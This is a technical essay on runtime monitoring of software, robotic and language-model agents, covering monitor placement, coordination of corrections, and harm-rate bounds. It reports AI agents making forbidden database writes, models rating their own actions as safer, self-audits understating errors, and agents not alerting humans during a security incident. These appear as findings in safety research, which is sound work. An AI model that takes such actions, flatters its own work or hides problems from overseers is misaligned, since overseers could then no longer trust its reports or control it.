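Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested corrections on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which agents serve customers of an airline and a shop. The study looked at forbidden writes, where an agent changes the database when it should have left it alone, for example by cancelling a booking that the airline's policy does not allow customers to cancel. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 conversations. Almost all of these were airline conversations, where the rate was 19.3%.

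Im then added three safeguards, or gates, one after another:

- Verification: a language model checks each write against the evidence. If the check fails, the system records this but lets the write proceed.
- Correction: the agent receives the objection and can revise the write up to twice. If the last version fails as well, it still proceeds.
- Safe termination: if the last version fails, the system blocks it and ends the conversation.

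Only the full set of gates could stop a write. Im compared it with no gates for two agent models in both domains and found no statistically significant effect. In the airline tasks with the smaller model, 11 forbidden writes occurred only without gates and 4 only with them, which suggests a benefit. In the shop with the larger model, the difference favoured having no gates. The agent correctly made or withheld a write in 17 conversations only without gates, and in 4 only with them. After allowing for the number of comparisons, both differences could be due to chance, but with so few cases the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

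The traces of two shop conversations show that the verifier's input left out evidence it needed. To keep this input short, the software passed on only the last 20 messages, cut each one after 800 characters, and reduced the 20 messages to 8 if the total was still too long. In one conversation, a customer wanted to change an order, which was allowed because the order was still pending. The word "pending" came 950 characters into the shop's record, so the verifier never received it. The verifier rejected the change five times for lack of evidence, and the system ended the conversation. In the other, shortening the input removed the messages in which the customer had proved her identity.

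In the shop, 59.4% of records were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% for the airline, which may be why the gates did worse in the shop. Im did not fix the fault and rerun the experiment, so nobody knows how much of the result it explains. The agents and the verifier were also old models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A newer verifier would probably judge the evidence better, but it would still have had to guess whether the order was pending.

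## When self-correcting agents disturb one another

Two warehouse robots reach opposite ends of a passage wide enough for only one. They run the same program, which has a law against entering the passage while another robot is in it. A robot that violates the law must back out, wait two seconds and try again. Both robots enter at the same moment, detect each other, back out and wait. Two seconds later both enter again, and they will keep repeating this as long as their timing stays the same.

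Each correction ends the violation that triggered it, but it is also a new action, and the other robot is taking the same one, so another violation follows. Computer scientists call this a livelock, in which the agents keep acting but none of them makes progress. In a deadlock, by contrast, each agent waits for another and none of them acts. Either robot's log would show a long series of violations corrected within seconds, which might look like good performance.

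### Breaking the tie

One remedy is a random delay. Suppose each robot waits a random whole number of seconds from 1 to 8, and a one-second difference is enough for the later robot to detect the other and stay out. The robots pick the same number with probability 1/8, and tie three times in a row with probability 1/512. A narrower range shortens the waits but produces more ties. Early Ethernet networks, in which computers shared a cable, handled colliding messages this way and widened the range of delays after repeated collisions.

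Random delays require no communication, but they do not guarantee that the loop ends by any particular time, which is a problem in a real-time system. They also fail if both robots generate their random numbers from the same starting value, which can easily happen when the robots run copies of one program.

A priority rule ends the loop at once. If the robot with the lower number goes first, robot 2 stays out until robot 1 has passed. But robot 2 may wait forever if lower-numbered robots keep arriving, or if robot 1 has broken down at the entrance. Letting the robot that has waited longest go first prevents new arrivals from delaying robot 2 forever, provided that the robots agree on the time. Handling a breakdown requires a time limit, but robot 2 could then enter just as robot 1 starts working again.

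### Robots that never collide and never arrive

Gentler corrections can also leave robots stuck. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (2017), by Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt, studies one such correction. Each robot's ordinary controller proposes a movement, and a filter changes it as little as possible to satisfy a barrier condition, which limits how quickly two robots can approach each other.

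For robots that can change speed instantly, a simple version works as follows. Let h be the distance between two robots minus the smallest safe distance. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin h can shrink only at a rate proportional to its size, so if it starts above zero it never reaches zero. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt use a more complicated margin that allows for braking.

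Suppose two robots drive straight at each other at 1 metre per second, γ is 1 per second, and each robot gets half of the permitted closing speed. The filter starts slowing them when the margin is 2 metres. When the margin is 1 metre, each can drive at up to half a metre per second. Five seconds after the slowdown begins, the margin is 1.3 centimetres and the robots have almost stopped.

The robots could safely drive around each other, but the filter chooses the permitted movement closest to the planned one. The plan is to go straight ahead, and slowing down changes it less than turning does. Proving that the robots never collide does not prove that they will arrive, because the barrier condition is a safety law and "each robot eventually reaches its target" is a liveness law.

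Wang, Ames and Egerstedt get the robots moving again with small, consistent sideways changes to their movements. The changes have to be consistent because two robots will pass each other if both veer to their own right, but end up face to face again if one veers left. The researchers tested their method on real wheeled robots whose ordinary controllers would have made them collide. The robots take a longer route and need room for it. In the narrow passage, one robot still has to back out, so the robots still need a priority rule.

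### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Many people have blamed automated trading systems whose self-protective actions harmed the market. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account in September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

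The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' timeline, given here in New York time.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts while the price falls rapidly |
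| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price stabilises and soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back at its earlier price |

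The selling program capped its sales at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Such a cap presumably helps a seller avoid overwhelming the market. But if nervous traders double the volume from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program's sales double too, from 900 to 1,800.

Trading firms had their own safeguards. In interviews with regulators, firms said that many of their automated systems had paused when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that people could assess the risk. Some firms then traded less or demanded better prices, and others withdrew. Each pause protected one firm but also removed a possible buyer. Many private investors had placed stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a security when its price falls to a set level. These orders limit an investor's loss if others are buying, but push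 the price down further if they are not.

The case that this self-protection worsened the fall is strongest for individual shares and funds, some of which were still falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. According to the regulators, stop-loss orders for these shares and funds met reduced buying interest and caused further declines. The pauses cannot have started the fall, because the regulators describe them as a reaction to the falling E-mini.

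The evidence for the E-mini is more mixed. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every transaction, including the accounts on both sides, to study two groups that buy and sell all day without building up large holdings: high-frequency traders, who account for much of the volume, and slower market makers. The market makers' trading pattern changed during the fall, but the high-frequency traders' did not differ significantly from that of the previous three days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they all switched off.

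Their everyday limits on holdings may have mattered more than any emergency stop. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while longer-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts during the fall than longer-term buyers bought. Shortly before the exchange's pause, high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped significantly further. A limit on holdings is sensible for each firm, but it also limits how much selling the group can absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that these trades caused the price changes, because trades and prices affect each other.

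According to Fortune (2016), US officials blamed the crash on Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from home. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others while intending to cancel them. Aldrich and colleagues examined the orders at millisecond resolution and considered it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's had caused the crash, but they found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

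In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasise a different mechanism. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices in line across markets by buying where a price is low and selling where it is high. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary, prices had already diverged across trading venues just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Their account would fit harmful self-protection if arbitrageurs withdrew to limit their own risk, but the price data do not establish why they withdrew.

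Unlike the firms' pauses, the exchange's five-second pause stopped all trades in the E-mini. It started automatically because a chain of stop orders threatened to move the price too far. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. When one firm pauses, the others can go on selling to fewer buyers, whereas stopping all trades gives buyers time to return. The timing suggests that this helped, although one recovery is weak evidence, especially since such a pause begins only after an extreme fall, when prices might have recovered anyway. The pause also could not stop the selling of individual shares elsewhere.

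### How aircraft agree on opposite corrections

Airliners carry a system that coordinates corrections much more closely. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control and is a last resort when control has failed to keep aircraft apart. The US aviation authority, the FAA, explains in its introduction to version 7.1 that TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. From their replies, it calculates their distance and altitude, and estimates the time to the closest approach:

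time = distance / closing speed

Two airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds before they meet. At a closing speed of 450 knots, the same distance leaves 80 seconds, which is why TCAS uses time to decide when to raise an alert.

The pilots first receive a traffic advisory, which helps them look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, they receive a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange their choices over a data link, so that one recommends climbing and the other descending. Usually one unit chooses first and the other takes the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher address switches. This priority rule has little downside here because neither aircraft has to wait.

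TCAS detects the danger and chooses the manoeuvre, but pilots normally carry it out. However, some Airbus aircraft have an autopilot mode for resolution advisories, and a related system for unmanned aircraft can respond automatically. Pilots can be slow, disagree with the advisory or misunderstand it. Some responded to "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by manoeuvring the wrong way, so TCAS version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off".

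A correction for one pair of aircraft can also disturb others. Studies before TCAS came into use found that 90% of advisories required a vertical movement of less than 300 feet, so an aircraft following one seemed unlikely to enter a third aircraft's airspace. In service, aircraft with version 6.04a often moved much further than 300 feet and disrupted the controllers' work. The designers of version 7.0 therefore tried to reduce the number of advisories and the size of the movements.

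### The collision at Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, but they collided, and all 71 people on board died. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, analysed the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The times below combine its timeline with intervals that the aviation journalist David Learmount reported.

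| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev is starting to descend when its TCAS advises "climb"; the Boeing's TCAS advises "descend" and its crew follows immediately |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's TCAS advises "increase climb", but the crew continues to descend |
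| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. One of them said "It says 'climb'", and another replied that the controller was "guiding us down".

The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly with each other, but nothing coordinated them with the controller. He had told the Tupolev to descend before TCAS told the Boeing to do the same, and the Tupolev crew did not tell him about their advisory. Either correction would probably have worked by itself. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, for example, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, holds that resolution advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

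TCAS might still have prevented the collision by reversing its advisories. Version 7.0 could do this when the other aircraft moved the wrong way, but not while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists this flaw as a contributing factor at Überlingen, where both aircraft were descending, and in an accident over Japan in 2001.

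Chludzinski (1999) describes an evaluation of version 7 on about two million simulated encounters, based on aircraft tracks recorded in US airspace. Its first goal was to study how reversals worked between two aircraft with TCAS. The flaw nevertheless remained when the system went into service. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) lists four events in the 18 months before Überlingen, in Japan, Belgium, France and Germany. It puts the probability of a late reversal while the other aircraft manoeuvres against its advisory at 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour in Europe, or about once every 213,000 hours.

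TCAS version 7.1, whose standard the authorities approved in 2008, allows reversals in what the Flight Safety Foundation calls a "vertical chase". If one crew does not follow its advisory, TCAS can reverse the advisory of the crew that does, and change the other to match. At Überlingen, that would have meant telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, which it was already doing. But if the Tupolev crew had obeyed the original "climb" advisory just as the Boeing reversed, both aircraft would have been climbing. The robots in the passage had the same problem, but the aircraft would have had no time to try again.

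### What the reductions in risk show

Safety studies cited by the FAA estimate that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, even after counting the ones it causes.

These estimates come from models rather than from comparing accident records before and after. They also depend on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding as intended. In both Japan and Überlingen, one crew manoeuvred against its advisory. The studies are therefore good evidence that coordinated corrections work when agents carry them out, but weaker evidence about what happens when one agent does not.

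Simulation can cover far more flight time than flight trials because it can skip the uneventful hours. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes tests of a successor to TCAS on simulated close encounters representing about 30 billion flight hours. The reliability of the results depends on how realistic the encounters are, including how the simulated pilots behave.

Coordination also requires each aircraft to detect the other. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes a collision over Brazil in 2006 that killed all 154 people on one of the aircraft. Both had TCAS, but the other aircraft's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. As a result, the first aircraft's TCAS could not detect the second aircraft, and the second aircraft's own TCAS was on standby.

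### Rules for coordinating corrections

These cases support several design rules, each of which has a price.

| Rule | Price |
|---|---|
| Give identical agents a way to act differently | Random delays have no guaranteed end, and priorities can leave an agent waiting |
| Make agents agree on compatible corrections before they act | Agents that are out of contact get no protection, or need a fallback |
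| Decide in advance which of two conflicting corrections takes precedence | An agent will sometimes ignore a lower-ranking instruction that was right |
| Pause all sides of an interaction together | Harmless activity stops too, and someone has to choose when to pause |
| Check whether the other agent is carrying out its part, and adapt if not | A late change may clash with late compliance |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rules. Simple arithmetic shows why identical delays fail, and TCAS has used coordinated advisories for decades. The rule about precedence addresses the conflict at Überlingen, but it works only if every crew knows and follows it. The evidence for pausing everyone comes mainly from a five-second pause in trading, and the rule needs a component with authority over the whole group. An exchange has that authority over its own market, but agents from different organisations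 may have nobody who can stop them all. Aircraft cannot pause in flight, so they need compatible movements.

Tests of the assembled system should include agents that respond late to a correction or do the opposite. A test in which every pilot obeys would never reveal the flaw in version 7.0. If each of five agents can obey a correction, ignore it or do the opposite, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of responses to a single conflict, even before the testers vary the timing.

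## Whether an agent can be trusted to monitor itself

Suppose A's clock runs fast and counts one second every 0.8 seconds. A waits one second by this clock between messages, so B receives one every 0.8 seconds, which breaks the rate law. A's control part doesn't report the violation because it measures the gaps with the same clock. B, or a relay between A and B, could detect it with its own clock.

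A monitor can run inside the agent it checks, in the agent's peers, or in an outside mediator. Its position determines what information it gets and which faults can disable both it and the agent.

### The case for the inside

Chopinaud and colleagues wanted the control inside the agent because of the information available there, because the agent can reason about its own recovery, and because a central component has drawbacks. Those drawbacks grow with the system. If 1,000 agents each produce ten events a second, a central monitor must process 10,000 events a second, and when it fails, all the agents run unchecked.

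The argument about information supports putting the probes inside the agent, but the component that evaluates the agent's behaviour can be elsewhere. Chopinaud and colleagues cite two systems that separate them. In the system by Martin Feather and co-workers, the agents send their events to an external monitor. In D. N. Lam and K. S. Barber's Tracing Method, developers analyse an agent's traces after the run to find out whether it acted for the right reasons.

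The agent can also plan its own recovery when an external monitor judges its behavior. AgentSpec, for example, sometimes lets a language model choose another action.

The remaining advantage of self-monitoring is that the monitor is close to what it checks. A control part can block A's message without waiting for a reply over the network, and a drone that has lost radio contact still has its monitor. A separate program on the same machine is nearly as close, although it shares that machine's faults.

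### The case for a mediator

Naftaly Minsky and Victoria Ungureanu made the classic case for outside enforcement with law-governed interaction, which they published in 2000. They wanted agents to be able to rely on a common law without having to trust each other's programs. Each agent has a controller, a trusted program that holds the law and a small record of the agent's past exchanges. With the rate law, a message from A to B would take these steps:

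1. A's controller receives the message and looks up when it last forwarded one to B.
2. If less than a second has passed, it blocks the message. Otherwise it updates its record and forwards the message to B's controller.
3. B's controller applies the law to the arriving message and delivers it to B.

MOSES, which the PUC-Rio thesis chapter compared with SCAAR, implements this design. Each controller needs only the law and its own agent's record, so the controllers can run on many machines. An outside monitor therefore does not have to be the central bottleneck that Chopinaud and colleagues wanted to avoid.

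AMELI, a platform that researchers near Barcelona presented in 2004, runs "electronic institutions", software counterparts of places like auction houses. The designer defines roles, conversations with fixed protocols, and rules for moving between conversations. Every agent that joins gets a "governor", which all its messages pass through. In an auction, the governor can refuse a bid that arrives before the round opens or comes from an agent registered only as a seller.

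In an open system, a mediator may be the only workable option, because the operator cannot insert control points or install a shield in another company's agent. Even if the company promised to insert the control points, the operator could not easily check that they were still there. But the operator can reject every message that has not come through a governor.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, apply the same principle to robots. They argue that safety rules are hard to audit or change when developers scatter them through prompts, planning code and controllers. Developers can test an outside layer separately and adapt it to a new site without changing the agent. In 1,000 simulated trials, their layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the share of runs that continued unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%.

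The full layer's advantage came from continuing to check during execution. Rival methods that checked actions only before execution did equally well at that stage, but they detected none of the violations that arose during execution, while the full layer detected 61.3%. A monitor inside the robot could also keep checking, so these figures do not show that monitoring from outside is better.

### What a mediator cannot observe

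Like the session-type monitor, a mediator that handles only messages cannot enforce the creation law unless B announces each creation. It also cannot tell whether an announcement is true. If C reports that it is busy when it is free, the mediator can check only that the protocol allows such a report at that point.

The restriction to messages matters less for language-model agents, which act mostly through tools. A mediator that controls both tool calls and messages observes nearly every action with an outside effect. It can still miss what happens within a call, as VIGIL did when an agent ran a script that deleted a file.

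### What shared causes do to the numbers

Assume that an agent breaks a law at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, or once in 1,000 hours on average, and that its monitor misses 1% of violations. If the misses have nothing to do with what caused the violations, uncaught violations occur at a rate of

10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is about one in 11 years. Now assume that a tenth of the violations have a cause that also blinds the monitor, as the fast clock does. The monitor misses all of these and 1% of the rest, so the rate is

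10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

or about one a year. The table shows how the rate depends on the share of violations with such a cause.

| Violations that also blind the monitor | Uncaught per hour, if it misses 1% of the others | Uncaught per hour, if it misses 0.1% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |

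In the bottom row, making the monitor ten times better at catching the other violations lowers the total by only 7%. An outside monitor may then be the better choice, even with less information. If it shares no causes with the agent, it can miss almost 11% of all violations and still match the inside monitor that misses 1% of the others.

An ordinary test of the monitor will not show how common the shared causes are. Suppose the developers get the 1% by making A send messages too early and counting how many the control part reports. A's clock works normally in these tests. To find shared causes, the developers would have to speed up the clock, fill the memory or remove a hook, and they can only test the causes they think of.

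Butler and Finelli analysed the same problem in systems that take a majority vote among three versions of a program, each written by a different team. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, at least two fail together in about 3 × 10⁻¹² of executions. At one execution per second, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failures are not independent, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

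It is considered reasonable to assume that physical faults in different processors are independent, because engineers can give each processor its own power supply and shield it from the others. Programming errors come from human reasoning, which can't be separated in this way. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

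Long tests can also miss coincident failures. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Independent failures would coincide about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the true rate is 10⁻⁷, a 100-year test still has a 92% chance of showing no coincident failures, and testers who assumed independence would underestimate the risk a thousandfold.

An uncaught violation requires two failures, one by the agent and one by the monitor. Moving the monitor outside the agent removes shared causes of failure, such as a common clock or memory, but it does not help with a mistake in the law. If an expert mistranslates the customer's sentence, the agent and all the monitors that work from that translation will make the same error.

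### A separate component or the same judgement

SCAAR's control part runs inside the agent, but its Petri nets do not depend on the agent's reasoning, so a planning error does not by itself stop the monitor from detecting errors.

Self-monitoring can mean something different for a language-model agent, where the model proposes a command and the software then prompts the same model to check whether the command is safe. If the model misread its instructions, or an attacker planted a false statement in a document, the source of the error is still in the input when the model checks the command. The share of violations with a common cause could then be much higher than a tenth.

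Some monitors are partly independent of the agent. A fresh copy of the model can check an action after seeing only the law, the proposed action and the relevant records, but it has the same training as the agent. A model from another developer also has different training, although models from different developers often make the same mistakes. VIGIL needs a language model to translate its rules, but a solver checks the agent's actions against them.

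### How well language models judge themselves

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated the same action as safer and more correct when the conversation presented it as their own than when it did not say who had taken it. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated and weaker for actions by people or other models that were falsely presented as its own, so the label alone does not explain it. The bias is a problem for coding agents that review their own changes.

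A partial remedy is to ask the model about the action in a new conversation without saying where the action came from. This should reduce its bias toward its own actions, but the model may still lack the knowledge to recognise the error.

Models also seem to have little special information about their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave and found that their answers were largely generic. On six evaluations where a high score meant harmful behaviour, models predicted scores 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent, or 0.09 lower when they had information about the test items. Yet the predictions for a generic agent matched the model's actual behaviour at least as accurately as the predictions for the model itself. On a capability test, where a high score reflects well on the model, models predicted higher scores when the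 question named them, so they were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves.

This comparison is exploratory because the researchers added it after seeing the results. It also concerns general tendencies, and a model might be better at explaining one particular action. Still, it weakens the argument about information when the agent is a language model. A probe that reads a variable in A's program gets information no outsider has, but asking a model about itself may yield little more than asking about models in general.

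*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) compared models' self-audits with a separate judge's assessments. Twelve models drew conclusions about users and then estimated how often they had inferred too much. Qwen3-8B put its own rate at 13.0%, the lowest of the twelve, while the judge put it at 48.7%, the highest. Kimi-K2.5 reported the highest rate, 58.2%, but the judge put it at 43.1%, near the middle. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60 across the twelve models, so models that reported lower rates tended to receive higher ones from the judge.

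The correlation is uncertain because so few models were tested, and one estimate puts it between −0.90 and 0.06. But even a correlation of zero would make the self-audits useless for choosing the safest model. The researchers suspect that some models are stricter about what they call a problem. The result may not carry over to a rule like "no payment without approval", because a precise written law might reduce differences in strictness and because unjustified guesses about users differ from harmful actions.

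A judge separate from the agent can still perform poorly. In the VIGIL study, the language model that judged whole traces found far fewer violations than the solver-based system.

### Other agents as monitors

B can check the rate law with almost no extra work, because it receives A's messages anyway. However, it has to allow for varying network delays. If A sends messages at 0.0 and 1.0 seconds, and they take 0.4 and 0.1 seconds to arrive, B receives them only 0.7 seconds apart, even though A obeyed the law.

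Other checks take time that the peer could spend on its own task, and an agent that notices a violation may not report it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports only three to six cases in OpenAI's July 2026 security incident in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did. Developers who want agents to report on each other should at least assign them the task and give them a way to do it.

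*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to pay agents for checking whether others follow the rules. In its example, agents post content on a website that bans abusive comments and copyrighted images, and another agent can check each post before it appears. Fines may not work, because an agent can leave and return under a new name. Instead, an agent pays one token to post and earns tokens by finding violations. Newcomers start with no tokens, so rejoining under a new name brings no advantage.

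Suppose 1% of posts break the rule by accident. A monitor that finds one earns 100 tokens, so it averages one token per check, which is the price of posting. The tokens come from other agents chosen at random, so the total stays constant. With too many tokens in circulation, nobody would need to volunteer, and with too few, agents often could not afford to post.

Alechina and colleagues prove that, if the agents are numerous and patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they volunteer to check posts whenever their tokens fall below a threshold. No agent can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. Every post gets checked in this equilibrium, so if the checks are reliable, no violation gets through. But in another equilibrium, nobody checks anything. The operator can announce the better one and ask the agents to follow it.

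Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the rule on purpose. If monitors caught every violation, no agent would attempt one. With no violations to find, the monitors would earn nothing and stop checking, and agents would again benefit from breaking the rule.

The solution is to check only some posts. Suppose an acceptable post is worth 1 to the agent and a forbidden one is worth κ, which is greater than 1. The system checks posts with probability

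1 − 1/κ

If κ is 2, the system checks half of the submissions. A forbidden submission is then worth 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1, so the agent gains nothing by breaking the rule. The operator sets a target for the share of submissions that are forbidden, say 1%. If the share rises to 2%, the system checks 75% of submissions until the share falls again. At the target, half of the forbidden submissions escape a check, so 0.5% of all submissions are violations that appear on the site.

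The operator can set the target as low as it likes, but a lower target requires a higher reward. With a target of 0.1%, a monitor earns 1,000 tokens for each violation it finds. The scheme depends on violations continuing to occur, because they give monitors an incentive to keep looking.

Checking must also prevent enough harm to justify the resources it uses. If each check reduces the monitor's payoff by 0.1 and 1% of posts break the rule by accident, checking every post benefits the system as a whole only when a published violation does more than 11 times as much harm as a post does good. A critical application easily meets this condition, but a discussion forum may not.

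Agents could collude by volunteering as monitors and approving each other's forbidden posts. Choosing monitors at random makes this harder. If ten of 1,000 volunteers collude, a post by one of them is assigned to another colluder only about 1% of the time. Alechina and colleagues show that coalitions up to a certain size cannot gain from colluding. In their simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens quickly settled into the pattern the scheme needs.

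The proofs assume that a check always detects a violation and that others can confirm the evidence almost instantly. These assumptions fit a copied image better than a subtly misleading comment. For matters of judgement, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (2017), by the same four researchers, proposes a related scheme that counts a submission as a violation if most of the community would consider it one. But if most of the community are copies of one model, they may all overlook the same problem.

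Both schemes are designed for agents that pursue their own gain. An organisation that owns all the agents can simply assign the checks, but it still has to pay for the computing time.

### Choosing where to put the monitor

| Position | Makes sense when | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The law concerns internal events, or the agent must react at once or work out of contact; the developers control its program | The same fault or attack is likely to affect the agent and the monitor, or the agent can alter the monitor |
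| Peers | They observe the relevant events anyway or earn enough by checking, and others can confirm their evidence | They are copies of the monitored agent, or can easily collude with it |
| Outside mediator | The agents have different owners or may be hostile, and everything the law concerns passes through the mediator | The agent can act without going through the mediator, or cannot wait for its reply |

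For a language-model agent, an inside monitor should be a separate component whose result does not depend on the model's evaluation of its own action. That evaluation can serve as an additional warning, but it should not be able to override the monitor.

One system can monitor from several positions. In the three-agent system, a mediator can enforce the rate law because all of A's messages to B pass through it. The creation law needs a probe inside B, but the component that produces the verdict can be outside B.

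An outside monitor can also back up an inside one. If the inside monitor misses 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ violations per hour, an outside monitor that catches 90% of them cuts the rate to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the inside monitor until it missed only the violations with a shared cause would still leave a rate of 10⁻⁴. But developers have to measure the 90% on violations that the inside monitor missed, since the outside monitor may do worse on these than on violations in general.

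## Combining runtime checks with validation before deployment

Suppose the customer will accept the three-agent system only if it does serious harm less than once in 10,000 hours. The developers cannot test every path through B, and they know that their monitor will miss some violations. But neither kind of evidence has to be sufficient alone, because testing and proof can show that violations are uncommon, and the monitor and its corrections can deal with most of those that still occur.

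### What developers still have to show

A runtime check replaces one large claim, that the agents always behave safely, with several smaller ones:

- The monitor gives the right verdicts.
- Every action that a law restricts passes through the monitor.
- The fallback keeps the system safe from any state in which it takes over.
- Detection and handover are fast enough.
- The laws cover the hazards.

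Developers can often prove the first claim, because many monitors have only a few states. The fallback needs more care, since it can do harm itself. Auto GCAS, for example, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) considers a navigation fault that could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. The suggested precautions include checking that each component still sends a regular signal and that incoming data are plausible.

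*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) describes automated proofs that the monitor samples the system often enough and that the safe controller can react before the system becomes unsafe. This timing matters for the warehouse robot, because the rule that it start braking 2.2 metres from an obstacle assumed an instant handover to the simple controller. If the handover takes 0.3 seconds at 2 metres per second, the robot travels another 0.6 metres, so the rule has to act at 2.8 metres. Developers can also test such rules in simulation. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that runs different switching rules in a variety of scenarios and collects data on their performance.

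### When this is easier than verifying the agent

A monitor can check an action regardless of how the agent chose it. To verify B's program, developers have to consider all its plans, but a monitor for the creation law only has to check whether a C is free when B issues the command. A proof about the monitor also remains valid if the developers give B a new language model, although they have to estimate again how often B breaks the law.

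The advantage disappears when the law is hard to check. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) notes that a monitor may have to make decisions under uncertainty, perhaps using machine learning itself. Verifying the monitor is then at least as difficult as verifying the function it checks. For example, to enforce a law that a delivery drone must not land near people, the monitor has to recognise people in camera images, which is probably the same task that the developers could not verify in the drone.

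A stricter law can be easier to check. If the drone may land only in fenced areas with known coordinates, the monitor needs only the drone's position. But this law also rules out many safe landing places.

### A bound on the rate of harm

Every harm either follows from a violation or does not. If it does, the monitor must have missed the violation or the correction must have failed. Assuming that each violation causes at most one harm, this gives

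h ≤ v × q + u

where h is the rate of harm, v is the rate of violations, q is the probability that detection or correction fails, and u is the rate of harms that no law covers. The true rate can be lower, because many uncaught violations do no damage.

The last term, u, includes mistranslated laws and some false alarms as well as forgotten hazards. If an expert mistranslates a law, the agent can obey the formal version and still do what the customer wanted to forbid. A false alarm that triggers a harmful correction belongs in u because no violation came before the harm.

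Suppose the agents break a law once in 100 hours, detection or correction fails once in 1,000 violations, and harms that the laws don't cover occur once in 10,000 hours.

| Case | v × q, per hour | u, per hour | Bound on h, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor (q = 1) | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻² |
| Monitor and correction | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Monitor and correction ten times as reliable | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
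| Original monitor, half as many uncovered harms | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

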